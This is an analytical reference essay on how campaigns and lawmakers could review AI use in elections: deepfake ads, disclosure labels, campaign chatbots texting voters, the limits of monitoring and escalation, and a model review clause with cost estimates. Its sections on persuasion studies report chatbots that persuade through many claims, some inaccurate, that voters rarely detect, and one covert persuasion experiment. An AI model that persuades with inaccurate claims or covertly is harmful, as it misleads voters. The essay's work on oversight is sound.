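The United States has had a rule of this kind for more than 20 years. Under a 2002 campaign finance law, candidates for federal office must state in their own radio and television ads that they approve the message. Supporters hoped candidates would be less willing to attack an opponent if they had to do it in their own voice.

The rule has had no obvious restraining effect. Attack ads remained common in federal campaigns, but court decisions in 2010 also let outside groups spend much more, so this alone doesn't show what effect the rule had. The statement might even make an attack more credible, if viewers take the candidate's willingness to stand behind the claim as a sign that it is sound.

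A rule requiring human review of AI messages could carry the same risk. If campaigns had to announce that a person had reviewed each message, the announcement might make voters trust a misleading message more.

The rule also doesn't cover much of the material at issue. It doesn't apply to online ads like the Schumer video, and an ad from an independent group carries the group's name instead of a candidate's approval, so a candidate can benefit from Front Line Action's board game without having to say he approves of it.

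### What labels and bans add

Lawmakers have mostly relied on other tools. According to Solender, four states prohibit certain deepfakes in political ads and 27 more require some form of disclosure. The three approaches do different things to an ad containing a quotation that AI invented:

| Measure | If nobody at the campaign has noticed | If the campaign knows and wants to run it |
|---|---|---|
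| Human approval | May catch it, if the reviewer checks the source | Lets it through, but may create evidence of who knew |
| AI label | Tells voters that AI was involved | The same, without telling them the quotation is false |
| Ban on deceptive content | May not apply, if the law requires intent | Prohibits it, if anyone enforces the ban in time |

The advantage of a label is that voters see it even when the campaign is dishonest, but the campaign has to add it, and many don't. More than 70% of the AI ads that the Wesleyan Media Project had found by October had no disclaimer. The real share is probably higher, because the project found some of the ads by searching for disclaimers. Leaving out the label was sometimes legal. For example, Georgia law didn't require the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican group, to disclose the deepfakes it ran of the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff having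 beauty treatments.

Labels also seem to do little to reduce persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read the same policy message with an AI label, a label naming a human expert or no label, and were persuaded about equally. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar result for conversations. Support for a policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who talked to an unlabelled chatbot, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a label. Almost 98% of the second group remembered the label afterwards, so few had missed it. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, however, did reduce its effect.

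Neither experiment tested a fake video of an opponent, and a viewer learns much more from an AI label on such a video than from one on a written argument. Whether AI wrote a text may not matter much to the reader. Knowing that software wrote "voted eleven times to raise property taxes" doesn't help her judge whether the candidate did.

Bans prohibit deceptive content regardless of who approved it, but they are hard to enforce before an election, and courts have blocked some of them. There is little evidence yet of how they affect campaigns. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared candidates before and after their states adopted laws on AI in elections and found no overall association between the laws and the amount of AI content. Federal candidates covered by a law used slightly less, but state and municipal candidates did not. However, they measured all detectable AI content, while most of the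 laws cover only deceptive material, often only in the last one to four months before a vote, so a law could have stopped every deceptive deepfake in a state with little change in the measured amount.

Review can make both labels and bans work better. Someone has to notice that an ad needs a label, and a record of approval can help to prove intent under a ban. Under the EU's labelling rule for text, however, review can remove the need for a label, even if the text is false. A party that checked a claim, found it false and published it anyway could at least try to argue that it had carried out the review.

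### The consultants' own test

AAPC, the consultants' trade body, has tried to draw the line in a different place. Under AAPC's *Meaningful Disclosure Framework*, published in 2026, it doesn't matter whether AI made an ad. What matters is whether the ad serves as evidence for a claim that the campaign can't prove. A consultant works through three questions:

1. Does the content imply a factual claim, such as that someone said something or was somewhere? If not, it is argument and needs no disclosure.
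2. Is there independent evidence for the claim? If so, the consultant should cite it, and disclosure is optional.
3. Is the content itself standing in as the evidence? If so, nobody should distribute it, with or without a label. If the answer is uncertain, the consultant should disclose.

An AI picture of an ordinary street in an ad about housing costs passes at the first question, while synthetic audio of an opponent saying something she never said fails at the third. For cases in between, AAPC recommends specific labels such as "Dramatization", "Re-enactment" or "Synthetic voice", which are more informative than "AI-generated".

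This is a better test than asking whether a person reviewed the ad, because it is about what the ad leads voters to believe. It would also cover a fake that someone made without AI. But for the Schumer video, the result depends on how the consultant describes the claim. If the claim is that Schumer said "Every day gets better for us", Punchbowl's article proves it and disclosure is optional. If the claim is that he said it with a gloating smile while families queued for food, the video is the only evidence and the committee should never have released it. AAPC's definition of fabrication includes changes to tone and context, which favours the second reading, but a consultant who wants to run the ad will choose the first.

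The framework is also inconsistent about disclosure. Under the second question, disclosure is optional when a claim has independent evidence. Yet one of AAPC's worked examples, an AI re-creation of a documented town hall meeting, calls for the label "Re-enactment". The example is the better guide because viewers could mistake the footage for a recording, even if the meeting took place.

In its earlier *Policy Statement on Generative AI* (2023), AAPC banned near-realistic deepfakes intended to lead voters to deceptive conclusions, refused to accept disclaimers as an excuse and threatened members with sanctions. Under the newer framework, labeling fabricated evidence still doesn't make it acceptable, but AAPC relies on members to apply the test in good faith. That leaves the decision with people who are paid to help candidates win, which was the original problem with human review.

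One of the association's arguments against general AI labels is that, according to its foundation's research, they reduce trust in the messenger even when the content is true. The framework gives no figures, so readers can't tell how large the effect is. Consultants also have an interest in avoiding labels that make their clients look bad, but independent research has found similar effects. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made a representative sample of UK adults rate content as less accurate but had little effect on the other reactions it measured.

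Together with the persuasion experiments, this suggests that a general label can make people trust an honest campaign somewhat less without doing much to weaken a misleading argument. AAPC's framework includes no test of whether its specific labels work better, though the chatbot experiment gives some reason to think that people respond to a disclosure when it contains useful information.

In one of AAPC's examples, a cloned voice reads a candidate's own script in a radio ad, and AAPC requires no disclosure because she authorised it. Some listeners might still want to know that the voice is synthetic, but her approval makes the message hers. Approval by the NRSC's staff, however careful, wouldn't make a video of Schumer his statement.

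## Can people oversee a chatbot that talks to thousands of voters?

A candidate can approve the script for a cloned voice before anyone hears it, but a campaign chatbot writes its answers only when voters ask questions. Staff can decide beforehand what the bot works from and read its answers later, but a voter may get a reply within 30 seconds, which leaves little time for anyone to review it first.

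### From phone calls to texts

In late 2023, "Ashley", an AI caller from the startup Civox, made thousands of phone calls for Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), its developers said no campaign in the world had previously used interactive AI calls customised to each recipient.

Swenson's *Congressional candidate’s voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment* describes a test in which Ashley answered questions about Daniels's positions accurately but gave false information when the conversation went off topic. In iNFOnews.ca, the developer said this was because the company had tested Ashley much more on politics than on food and nutrition. Some voters talked to Ashley at length, but many gave one-word answers, as they might to a bank's phone system.

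The Nation (2024) quoted plans for tens of thousands of AI calls a day, and soon more than 100,000. In February 2024, an FCC ruling made cold calls to mobile phones with AI voices legally risky but did not cover texts, which gave campaigns that wanted AI conversations a good reason to hold them by text. AI calls may return, since a Republican operative told Axios in April 2026 that AI agents phoning voters to persuade them were on the horizon.

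In the 2026 midterms, a person usually wrote and sent the first text, and the AI answered whoever replied. Some systems can also send the opening text, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. This makes little difference to oversight, because one person can review a single opening text for everyone who will get it, but the AI's replies are harder to review.

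CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, published four days before the election, reported that these bots could hold thousands of conversations in a day and that some try to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia, used the bots although he calls himself "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block data centres without local consent. He said this was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign, but he saw the bots as another way to make people feel listened to.

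Vector Political gives the clearest figures on scale. Its partner Marty Santalucia told Javaid in July that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. That is about 1% of the texts, although Santalucia also said that 5–10% of people respond. Both figures could be right if Vector counts only longer exchanges as conversations. If each text went to a different person, a 5–10% response rate would mean roughly 125,000 to 250,000 replies, and 12,500 to 50,000 exchanges of ten or more texts. Many of the other replies were probably requests to stop, but the bot may have answered far more people than the number of conversations suggests.

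Rival texting firms object to the whole practice. Josh Justice of Peerly told Javaid that a disclaimer makes AI texting "a lot better" but defeats its original purpose. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which serves progressive groups, thinks the risks outweigh the benefits, because a bot may give false information or a voter may get it to say something horrific in the candidate's voice. Both firms compete with the AI companies, so they have a commercial interest in objecting. Rifkin's objections are easy to test, though, and Ashley had already shown a mild form of one of the problems he describes.

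Santalucia also said that clients don't like to talk publicly about using these bots, partly to protect their methods and partly because they don't know how the public will react. That secrecy removes the public scrutiny that has exposed false content elsewhere. Reporters found the invented news stories on Sheriff Bilal's website because anyone could read them, but a false answer in a private text may be visible only to the vendor and the voter who received it.

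### The Wisconsin Supreme Court race

The best-documented case comes from Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, hired Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. According to figures the group gave Wisconsin Public Radio for *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded.

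Deseret News later said the same campaign generated more than 10,000 "conversations" in less than three weeks. The group itself said only that people responded, which would include anyone who wrote back "who is this?" About 0.9% of recipients replied, far below the rate Santalucia gives for texting in general.

Taylor won easily, but the win doesn't show whether the bot affected the vote. If one conversation in 20 had changed a vote, the bot would have changed about 500 votes.

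The text that Wisconsin Public Radio saw disclosed that it came from "a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions". Convos had given the bot Taylor's voting history, her policy positions and election details that voters asked about. Tom Carroll, the company's chief executive, said the bot differed from ChatGPT and Gemini because it relied only on data from Defend Our Courts.

Restricting a chatbot's sources limits the material it works from, but a chatbot that answers free-form questions in any language still composes its own answers. It can misread a vote, merge two bills or leave out the condition that made a statement true.

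Taylor's campaign told Wisconsin Public Radio that it couldn't control outside groups and that voters should examine the candidates independently. A rule requiring candidates to sign off on their own chatbots would therefore not have covered the largest reported chatbot operation in the race. To cover that operation, the rule would have to apply to whoever runs or pays for the bot.

### Persuasion and accuracy

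Experiments show that these conversations can change people's opinions, which makes mistakes in them matter more. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues had AI systems and people argue for policy positions in text chats. Across the first two studies, AI raised agreement by 13.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat unrelated to politics. Elite debaters raised it by 8.3 points after choosing the issues and researching them for about eight hours. Each debater had reached at least the semifinals of a big international tournament.

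The AI's advantage over coached debaters probably came from the amount of information it gave. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds. The AI wrote 294 words in less than a second and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 claims and its advantage disappeared.

Campaign bots may therefore be less persuasive than the ones in the experiment. Convos has its bots open with a sentence, an introduction and a question, and 294 words is long for a text message. The participants were also paid, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An election usually comes much sooner, so the effect on voting day could be anywhere between those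 two figures.

The findings on accuracy are more troubling for anyone overseeing a bot. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could also barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and the feeling that the persuader had lied was 0.05. A campaign that waits for complaints will therefore miss most false answers, because the voters who received them are often satisfied.

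An earlier and larger experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025, found that the techniques that made AI models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A vendor that adjusts its chatbot to persuade more voters could unintentionally make it less accurate. Whoever approves such a change should see the results of an accuracy test as well as the persuasion figures.

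Covert persuasion seems to work much less well than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot covertly argued against people's views on a universal basic income over eight weeks. It shifted their views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the data only just rule out an effect of zero. A single openly persuasive conversation had about ten times the effect.

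The researchers compare the covert effect with the effect of campaign advertisements on how much people like a candidate. Both are small, so the covert effect may still matter across millions of users. But the comparison suggests that a regulator with limited time should worry more about open, focused conversations, which are what campaigns are buying.

### What each control can do

Carroll lists several safeguards in Campaigns & Elections' *Campaigns Need AI Guardrails Before the 2026 Midterms*. Bots should work from approved material and verified public information, avoid inventing positions or giving legal advice, keep records that staff can review, and pass sensitive or unexpected questions to a person. Campaigns should correct mistakes. With testing, live monitoring and a way to switch the bot off, this makes eight controls:

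| Control | What it can catch | What gets past it | When a person acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved source material | False or outdated facts in the bot's material | Facts the bot distorts or makes up | Before launch |
| Blocked subjects | Risky topics the campaign foresaw | Unexpected topics and unusual wording | Before launch |
| Testing | Faults that appear reliably in the test | Rare faults and untested topics | Before launch |
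| Live monitoring | Abuse, baiting, obvious nonsense | Fluent false answers | Usually after the first bad answer |
| Escalation | Questions that meet a set condition | Wrong answers that don't meet it | Before the answer, if the bot waits |
| Transcript review | Common faults and patterns | Rare faults, if staff read only a sample | After the answer |
| Correction | Lasting effects of a known error | Voters who have already acted on it | After the answer |
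| Shutdown | Further bad answers | Everything already sent | After someone finds a fault |

Escalation is the only control that reliably involves a person after a voter asks a particular question and before the voter gets an answer. The three controls before launch also come before any harm, but as in template approval, a person judges only the kinds of answers the bot is likely to give, and here the voter supplies half of the conversation.

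### Before launch

Approving the source material probably gives the most protection for the time it takes. One person can check every claim in a 100-claim fact sheet against its source in a day or two. The same person can remove claims that are true but easy to garble, such as one about a procedural vote that could be mistaken for a vote on the bill.

Material about voting needs different treatment because it can change after approval. Carroll points out that a wrong answer about where to vote or what identification to bring is harder to detect than a fake ad and more likely to keep someone from voting. General chatbots now make fewer obvious mistakes about elections, but CyberScoop reported in August 2026 that they still give voters less complete information than state and local sources do.

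A campaign could load the official list of polling places into its bot, as Convos loaded election details in Wisconsin, or block questions about them and send everyone who asks a link to the election office's website. The link is less convenient, but the election office will update the site when a polling place moves. A campaign that wants its bot to answer needs someone to check the list every day and record each check.

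Blocking works best for subjects that are easy to recognise. A bot can probably identify "Where do I vote?" in most wordings. It will do worse with "I moved in with my sister last month, am I still good for Tuesday?", which is about registration but mentions neither that nor voting. Blocking too much can also make voters distrust the candidate. Someone who asks about abortion and gets a polite refusal may conclude that the candidate is hiding something.

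Testing should cover the questions the campaign hopes nobody will ask. Ashley performed well on the candidate's platform because its developers had concentrated on that, but voters don't know which topics a company has tested. Some testers should try to bait the bot, repeat a false claim until it agrees, or pretend to be a reporter. Testers should repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the underlying model or the campaign changes the fact sheet.

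Campaigns can easily overlook the problem of bots that speak languages their staff can't read. Ashley could speak more than 20 languages, and Carroll says his bots reply in any language. A campaign whose staff read only English and Spanish can't test answers in Hmong or Polish, or review the transcripts without relying on machine translation. Limiting the bot to languages that someone on the staff can read would be safer, though it would give up a real benefit to voters.

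### While the voter waits

Monitoring a chatbot live is difficult because it sends replies so quickly. If a bot has 3,000 conversations in a day and sends six replies in each, spread evenly over ten hours, a new reply goes out every two seconds. A volunteer who presses "send" 2,000 times an hour has about the same time for each text, but the person monitoring the bot also needs to know what the voter asked.

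The real workload would be less even, because replies bunch up after a mass text or a debate, when the campaign's staff are also busiest. Carroll told Deseret News that everyone Convos has texted can write back at any time for the rest of the campaign. In Wisconsin, that meant more than a million people could start a conversation, day or night.

One person can still watch for signs of trouble, such as insults, very long exchanges or a sudden rise in questions on one topic. Software can put these conversations at the top of the screen. But at this speed, the person can't notice that the bot has given the wrong year for a tax vote. Monitoring a few conversations closely would be better for catching such errors, and it should be described as sampling.

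Escalation uses people more efficiently because it brings them only the conversations that need them, but it works only if the bot hands over a question before answering it. If a voter asks whether a past conviction stops her from voting, the bot should say that a person will reply and then stop. If it answers first and flags the conversation for later, staff don't see the answer until after the voter has received it.

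The conditions also shouldn't depend too heavily on the bot flagging its own uncertainty, because it may invent a polling place without indicating any doubt. Conditions that software can check independently of the bot are safer, such as any mention of registration, identification, disability access, threats or self-harm, or any request for a human.

Someone has to answer each conversation that meets a condition. If 5% of those 3,000 conversations do, and each takes a person six minutes, that makes 150 conversations and 15 hours of work, or two people for the day. If the rate rises to 20%, the campaign needs eight people, and it will be tempted to change the conditions so that fewer conversations meet them. Before launch, a campaign should estimate how many people it will need and send fewer opening texts if it doesn't have them. When nobody is on duty, the bot can give the election office's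 number and say when someone will reply.

Alternatively, a person could approve every reply. With six replies per conversation and 30 seconds for each, 20,000 conversations would take 1,000 hours. The experiments suggest one reason campaigns would resist this, since an AI limited to human length and speed was about four points less persuasive. But the researchers limited both together, and their evidence suggests the loss came mainly from shorter replies making fewer claims. A campaign that already sends short texts might lose little persuasion by making voters wait a minute for a reply.

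### After the answer

Reading the transcripts afterwards takes the same time. At three minutes each, 20,000 conversations take 1,000 hours, and 30,000 take 1,500. Reading a 5% sample of the 20,000, or 1,000 conversations, takes 50 hours.

These totals are more manageable than they look. Vector's conversations took place over about half a year, so one full-time employee could have read nearly all of them at the lower figure. Short bursts are harder to review. In Wisconsin, reading 10,000 conversations held in less than three weeks would have taken 500 hours, or more than four full-time employees over that period. Reading 3,000 conversations from a single day takes 150 hours, or 19 people working eight hours each.

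A reviewer with three minutes per conversation has time only to read it, and only if it is short. In the persuasion experiment, the unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which take eight minutes to read. Checking its 37 claims in three minutes would leave less than five seconds for each. Even the restricted version made 12 claims, which would leave 15 seconds each. A reviewer who knows the fact sheet well can recognise answers that depart from it, but she will have to set aside anything unfamiliar and look it up later.

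A sample of conversations will show whether the bot is often rude, evasive or wrong about the candidate's tax plan, but it can easily miss a rare error. Campaigns can do better with little extra work by reading every conversation that mentions voting procedures and sampling the rest. If 4% of 20,000 conversations mention them, that adds 800 transcripts and 40 hours of reading.

However the transcripts are sampled, reviewers read them after the voter has the answer, so a correction has to reach her before she acts on it. Suppose a voter asks on Monday evening where to vote, and the bot gives her the address from the last election. She goes there after work on Tuesday and finds a locked school. A reviewer who reads the transcript on Wednesday may prevent the next error, but the voter has lost her vote. If the reviewer reads it on Tuesday morning, there is still time to text her. For questions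 about voting, a review within an hour is far more useful than a thorough one the following week.

There is more time to correct false claims about candidates, though a correction may not fully undo their effect. Psychologists have often found that people keep relying on information after learning it was wrong. The voter may also have passed the claim on to her family.

Voters who receive a false answer and then write "stop" won't get the correction, because Convos honours requests to stop receiving texts, as it should. A campaign could ask its lawyers in advance whether it may send each of these voters a single correction about voting procedures. It could also post corrections on its website, but few people would look for them there.

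Shutting down the chatbot limits the damage from a fault that someone has already noticed. It works only if the person on duty has the authority to do it and doesn't need to reach the vendor's engineers first. Voters who write to a number that doesn't reply may assume that the campaign is ignoring them, so a fixed message with a link to the election office should replace the bot.

An AI company can shut down a political chatbot, but only the campaign or group that runs it can be sure of keeping it off. According to the Social Science Research Council, OpenAI, which doesn't allow campaign chatbots, suspended Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s and Dean Phillips's in 2024, but Kennedy's came back using another provider's model.

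### Disclosure, bans on imitation and public answers

Lawmakers have mostly focused on making campaigns tell voters when they are talking to a machine. Javaid reports that campaigns in North Dakota and California must disclose in their first message that they are using a virtual assistant, and that New Jersey may soon require disclosure when campaigns use generative AI to give voters information about elections. California's requirement would go further than the 2018 bot law's ban on deception.

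"First message" is ambiguous when, as is usual, a volunteer writes the opening text and the bot takes over once the voter replies. A campaign might argue that its first message came from a person and so needed no disclosure. But voters are better off knowing about the bot before they decide whether to answer. A rule should therefore cover the opening text whenever AI may handle the reply, and should require the bot to repeat the disclosure when it takes over.

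Telling voters they are texting an AI may hurt campaigns less than they fear. Andrew Missey of Convos told Campaigns & Elections that some people are more willing to reply, and have longer conversations, when they know. That is an anecdote from someone selling the product, and Convos encourages disclosure without requiring it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), by contrast, describes penalties both for using AI and for trying to persuade. But its participants, in the United States and Britain, were asked to imagine a campaigner or an AI chatbot contacting them about an issue they cared about. People may react differently to a real chatbot that has just answered their question about property taxes.

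Telling voters that they're talking to a bot doesn't make its answers correct, just as labeling an advertisement doesn't make it accurate. The Wisconsin bot identified itself clearly, but that wouldn't have helped a voter if the bot had misreported one of Taylor's votes.

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court went further in February 2024. Under its rules, campaigns may use chatbots and avatars to communicate with voters, for example as a virtual assistant, if they disclose the AI. They may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person, even with a label. Some of the American platforms Javaid describes train their bots to sound like the candidate, so they would have to change their product to sell it in Brazil.

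The ban deals well with part of Rifkin's objection, because a horrific remark does less damage if it doesn't come in the candidate's voice. It also protects the idea that a candidate's words are hers. But an assistant can give the wrong polling place as easily as a chatbot that imitates the candidate, so the controls on accuracy are still needed.

Takahiro Anno, a software engineer who came fifth among 56 candidates for governor of Tokyo in 2024, had an AI avatar of himself answer voters' questions, including on a YouTube livestream. Brazil's rule would apparently prohibit this. The avatar answered about 8,600 questions. Reviewing that many answers at 30 seconds each would take about 72 hours, which a small team could manage over a campaign.

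The team also didn't have to find every mistake itself, because reporters, rivals and supporters could hear the avatar's answers on the livestream and object to them. They can't do that with a private text to an undecided voter in Wisconsin. A texting campaign can't publish its conversations without exposing the people who wrote to it, but it could publish the fact sheet and the list of blocked subjects, and give reporters and opponents a number they could text to question the same bot.

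## How could a review rule be written so that it can be tested?

A review rule is usually some version of "all AI-generated content must be reviewed by a human". Suppose a campaign emails 40,000 voters an AI-written attack on an opponent's tax record, a reporter finds a mistake, and the campaign replies that a human reviewed the email. The reporter learns little from that reply. The rule leaves open whether the email still counts as AI-generated after a staff member has rewritten half of it, and whether the person who typed the prompt can also be the reviewer. The reviewer may have read a draft that someone later changed, looked only for typos, or had no power to stop the email. The rule also doesn't require anyone to record what the reviewer did.

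The same sentence can also penalise careful work. A campaign that tests its chatbot for a week and then reads every transcript may still break the rule, because nobody approved the replies before voters saw them.

A rule is testable if two people who look at the same evidence will usually agree on whether the campaign followed it. Writing a rule this way makes it slightly longer.

### A model clause

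This clause is an illustration written for this reference, not the text of an existing rule:

> 1. A campaign, or a contractor working for it, may not release AI content to the public until a named person has approved it at the level of review required for that kind of content.
> 2. The reviewer must see the content as the public will receive it, and must check each factual claim against a source that no AI system wrote.
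> 3. The reviewer must be able to change, delay or stop the release.
> 4. If software will write or vary the wording after approval, the reviewer must instead approve its instructions and source material, test its output before release and check a random sample of what it sends.
> 5. The campaign must keep a record of what the reviewer saw, checked and decided until one year after the election.
> 6. Approval does not excuse a claim that the campaign knew to be false.

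"AI content" here means text, images, audio or video that an AI system wrote or changed in substance. A spelling correction doesn't count, but shortening an answer does, since it can change the meaning. The clause includes contractors because a consultant's use of ChatGPT led to the invented stories on Sheriff Bilal's website.

Outsiders often can't tell whether AI wrote something, so a campaign could avoid review under this definition by denying that it used AI. Requiring review of all mass messages, whether a person or AI wrote them, would prevent that and catch human errors too. It would also give new duties to campaigns that have never used AI, which a party could justify more easily than a legislature could.

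A rule that names the reviewer gives a reporter or auditor someone to question. If the rule also requires the reviewer to see the content as the public will receive it, the review has to happen after the last edit. For Ala Stanford's questionnaire, that would have meant reading the answers after Claude shortened them.

The standard in part 2 is deliberately narrow so that people can check compliance. An auditor can look up a roll-call vote or a county's list of polling places and see whether it supports the claim. A broader standard, such as "accurate and fair", would also cover an ad that misleads people with correct figures, but auditors would often disagree about what is fair.

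Part 3 is stricter than the "send" button test the FCC's consumer bureau applied to texting, which a volunteer could pass without being able to change a word. An auditor can test the reviewer's power by checking the software's settings and what happened the last time she rejected something. Part 5 provides the evidence for all the other parts, and part 6 covers a candidate who learns that a claim is false and runs it anyway.

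### Matching the review to the content

Treating every use of AI alike would either bury reviewers in trivial work or set a standard too low for the messages that can do serious harm. The clause therefore needs a schedule, which might look like this:

| Content | Review before release |
|---|---|
| Internal notes | None, but staff mark claims that nobody has checked |
| Ordinary posts and emails | One person reads the final version and checks any facts in it |
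| Voting information | One person compares it with the election office's website on the day of release |
| Factual claims about a candidate | Someone who didn't draft the message opens the source for each claim |
| Synthetic likeness of a real person | As above, plus evidence for what the person appears to say and do, and sign-off by a senior person |
| Live conversation | One person approves the instructions and fact sheet, tests the bot and sets the conditions for escalation |

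Leaving out internal notes lets reviewers spend their time on what voters will see. The consultants AAPC surveyed found AI most valuable for internal work, so covering it would add a lot of reading. But an invented figure in a research memo may reach the public through a speech written by a person, and the clause doesn't cover such speeches. Marking unchecked claims takes little effort, but people will sometimes leave out the mark when they copy a sentence.

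Having a second person check an ordinary post takes a few minutes, and a check like this would have caught the chatbot's stray note in Stanford's questionnaire. The delay seems acceptable as long as the reviewer doesn't have to be senior, though campaigns will object that they need to react to a debate while people are still watching it, and that a rival whose staff write their own posts needs nobody's approval.

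The case for strict review is strongest for voting information, because the facts are easy to look up and a voter who misses the election can't vote later. But if the rule is too burdensome, campaigns may stop mentioning polling hours, and some supporters will miss a reminder. Copying fixed wording from the election office avoids most of this problem, since one person can check the wording each morning for everyone.

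Claims about candidates take the most time per message to check, but the extra work is justified because campaigns have the most to gain from getting these facts wrong. For the same reason, someone other than the drafter should check them. The category includes praise as well as attacks, because a candidate who exaggerates her own record also misleads voters, and because US courts are suspicious of laws that restrict only criticism.

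The requirement for synthetic likenesses would have stopped the NRSC's video of Chuck Schumer, because the committee had no evidence that he grinned as the video showed. It would also stop a lot of satire, which depends on showing people doing things they never did. A party can reasonably give up such satire in its own advertising, but a legislature can't easily impose that restriction on everyone.

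Live conversation is the least satisfactory level because reviewers read the least of its content before release, even though that content varies the most. The only real defence for this is that approving each reply would remove the speed that campaigns are paying for. Limiting the bot to fixed text for voting information reduces the worst harm.

The required level of review can then rise with the size of the audience and the difficulty of correcting a mistake. A campaign might need a second independent reader if a message will reach more than 10,000 people, or if there would be no time to correct it before they vote. The number is arbitrary, but it gives auditors a threshold they can check, whereas they may disagree about whether an audience was "large". The count should include every message from the same template or prompt, or a campaign could avoid the second review by sending five batches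 of 9,000. Audience size isn't enough on its own, though, because a wrong polling address can keep someone from voting even if the campaign sent it only to her.

### What review costs

Reading one million individual texts at 20 seconds each would take about 5,556 hours, or a week's work for 139 full-time employees. Approving 40 templates at ten minutes each would take less than seven hours. Because the difference is so large, campaigns will review only templates if a rule accepts that for every message.

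That is fine when the software fills in only a name and a town. It can also work with more variety if a person has approved each phrase. Suppose each of the 40 templates has three gaps and ten approved phrases for each gap. The software can make 1,000 versions of each template, but the reviewer has only 1,200 phrases to read, which takes about another seven hours at 20 seconds each. The reviewer could still miss a bad combination, such as thanking a retired teacher for her work in the classroom this year.

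Template approval doesn't work as a check on facts when AI writes the wording. A reviewer might approve the instruction "explain how the candidate's health plan would help this voter". The software might then tell a nurse in a small town that the plan will reopen the local maternity ward, although the plan doesn't mention maternity wards. The reviewer couldn't have caught the error, because the sentence didn't exist when she approved the instruction.

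If one text in a thousand contains a claim like that, a run of a million includes about 1,000 of them. Sampling is the cheapest way to find out:

| What a person reads | Time | What can get through |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 texts | 5,556 hours | Faults that take more than 20 seconds to check |
| 3,000 random texts | 17 hours | Most individual faults, though the sample will probably include a few |
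| 40 templates and 1,200 approved phrases | 13 hours | Bad combinations |
| 40 templates, with AI free to vary the wording | 7 hours | Anything the AI adds |

If a fault occurs once in a thousand texts, a sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one instance. If the reviewer misses half of the faults in the texts she reads, she needs about 6,000 texts and 33 hours for the same chance of noticing one. The campaign should generate the whole run, hold it while she reads the sample, and send it only after fixing whatever she finds. This is partly why part 4 of the clause requires a test before release. A campaign can't hold a chatbot's live replies for review in this way.

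Review also takes some of the time that AI saves. In 2023, Tech for Campaigns sent supporters of 16 campaigns two versions of an email, one written by people alone and one written with help from Google's chatbot Bard. The AI-aided version raised 3.5 times as much money per hour of work, according to Axios' *AI turbocharges campaign fundraising* (2024). That autumn, the group also sent 25 emails for four candidates for Virginia's House of Delegates, in human-only and ChatGPT-aided versions.

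Dollars per hour can rise because an email raises more or because it takes less time. If both versions raised the same amount, a ratio of 3.5 could mean that AI cut the time for an email from 105 minutes to 30. Adding a 20-minute source check to the AI version alone would reduce the ratio to 2.1, still a large gain. But Tech for Campaigns later claimed only that AI cut drafting time by a third. At that rate, the same email would take 70 minutes, or 90 with the source check, and the campaign would save only 15 minutes. The check is still worth doing for an attack on an opponent, but a campaign that expects AI to save most of its writing time may be disappointed.

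### Letting software check first

Software can do some of the checking before a person reads anything. NGP VAN (2026), the main technology supplier to Democratic campaigns, has launched Disclosure Inspector, which uses AI to look for possible problems in campaign finance reports before a committee submits them to the Federal Election Commission. The tool lists items for the treasurer, who decides what to do about them, but it can't edit the report.

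The tool was in a closed test in April 2026 and doesn't check messages to voters, so it is useful here mainly for its design. The company's own announcement quotes one anonymous tester as saying that it found problems that would otherwise have come up only in legal review. That is weak evidence, but having software search and a person with legal responsibility decide is a sensible division of labour.

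Twilio's *Compliance Toolkit for Programmable Messaging* describes a feature that customers can turn on to automatically check every text they send to US numbers for possible violations, such as arriving during quiet hours. A text that gives the wrong election date can still pass this check.

A campaign could have software compare every date, address, dollar amount and vote in a message with its approved fact sheet, and hold any message that doesn't match. If the software held 1% of a million texts, a person would need about 167 hours to spend a minute on each. This check would catch an invented bill number, but it would be much less likely to catch a sentence that uses the right number and misdescribes the bill.

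The rule should treat a clean result from the software as a reason to spend less time on a message, never as approval. The European Commission takes the same view of AI review under the EU's labelling rule. Someone should also read a sample of the messages the software passed.

### Could a campaign earn lighter review?

A rule might start strict and loosen as a system proves itself. Utah is trying this in medicine. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review) that the state had let Nolla Health's AI system write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review.

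ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it. The second stage covers 500 patients, and the system issues prescriptions by itself while a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a sample each week. The system can choose only from approved treatments, and it doesn't handle severe acne or prescribe pills.

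In an earlier Utah pilot for renewing prescriptions, physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and later about 10% at random, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. A campaign could likewise count a bot's answers separately for each subject, so that a good record on the candidate's biography wouldn't reduce the review of its answers on tax policy.

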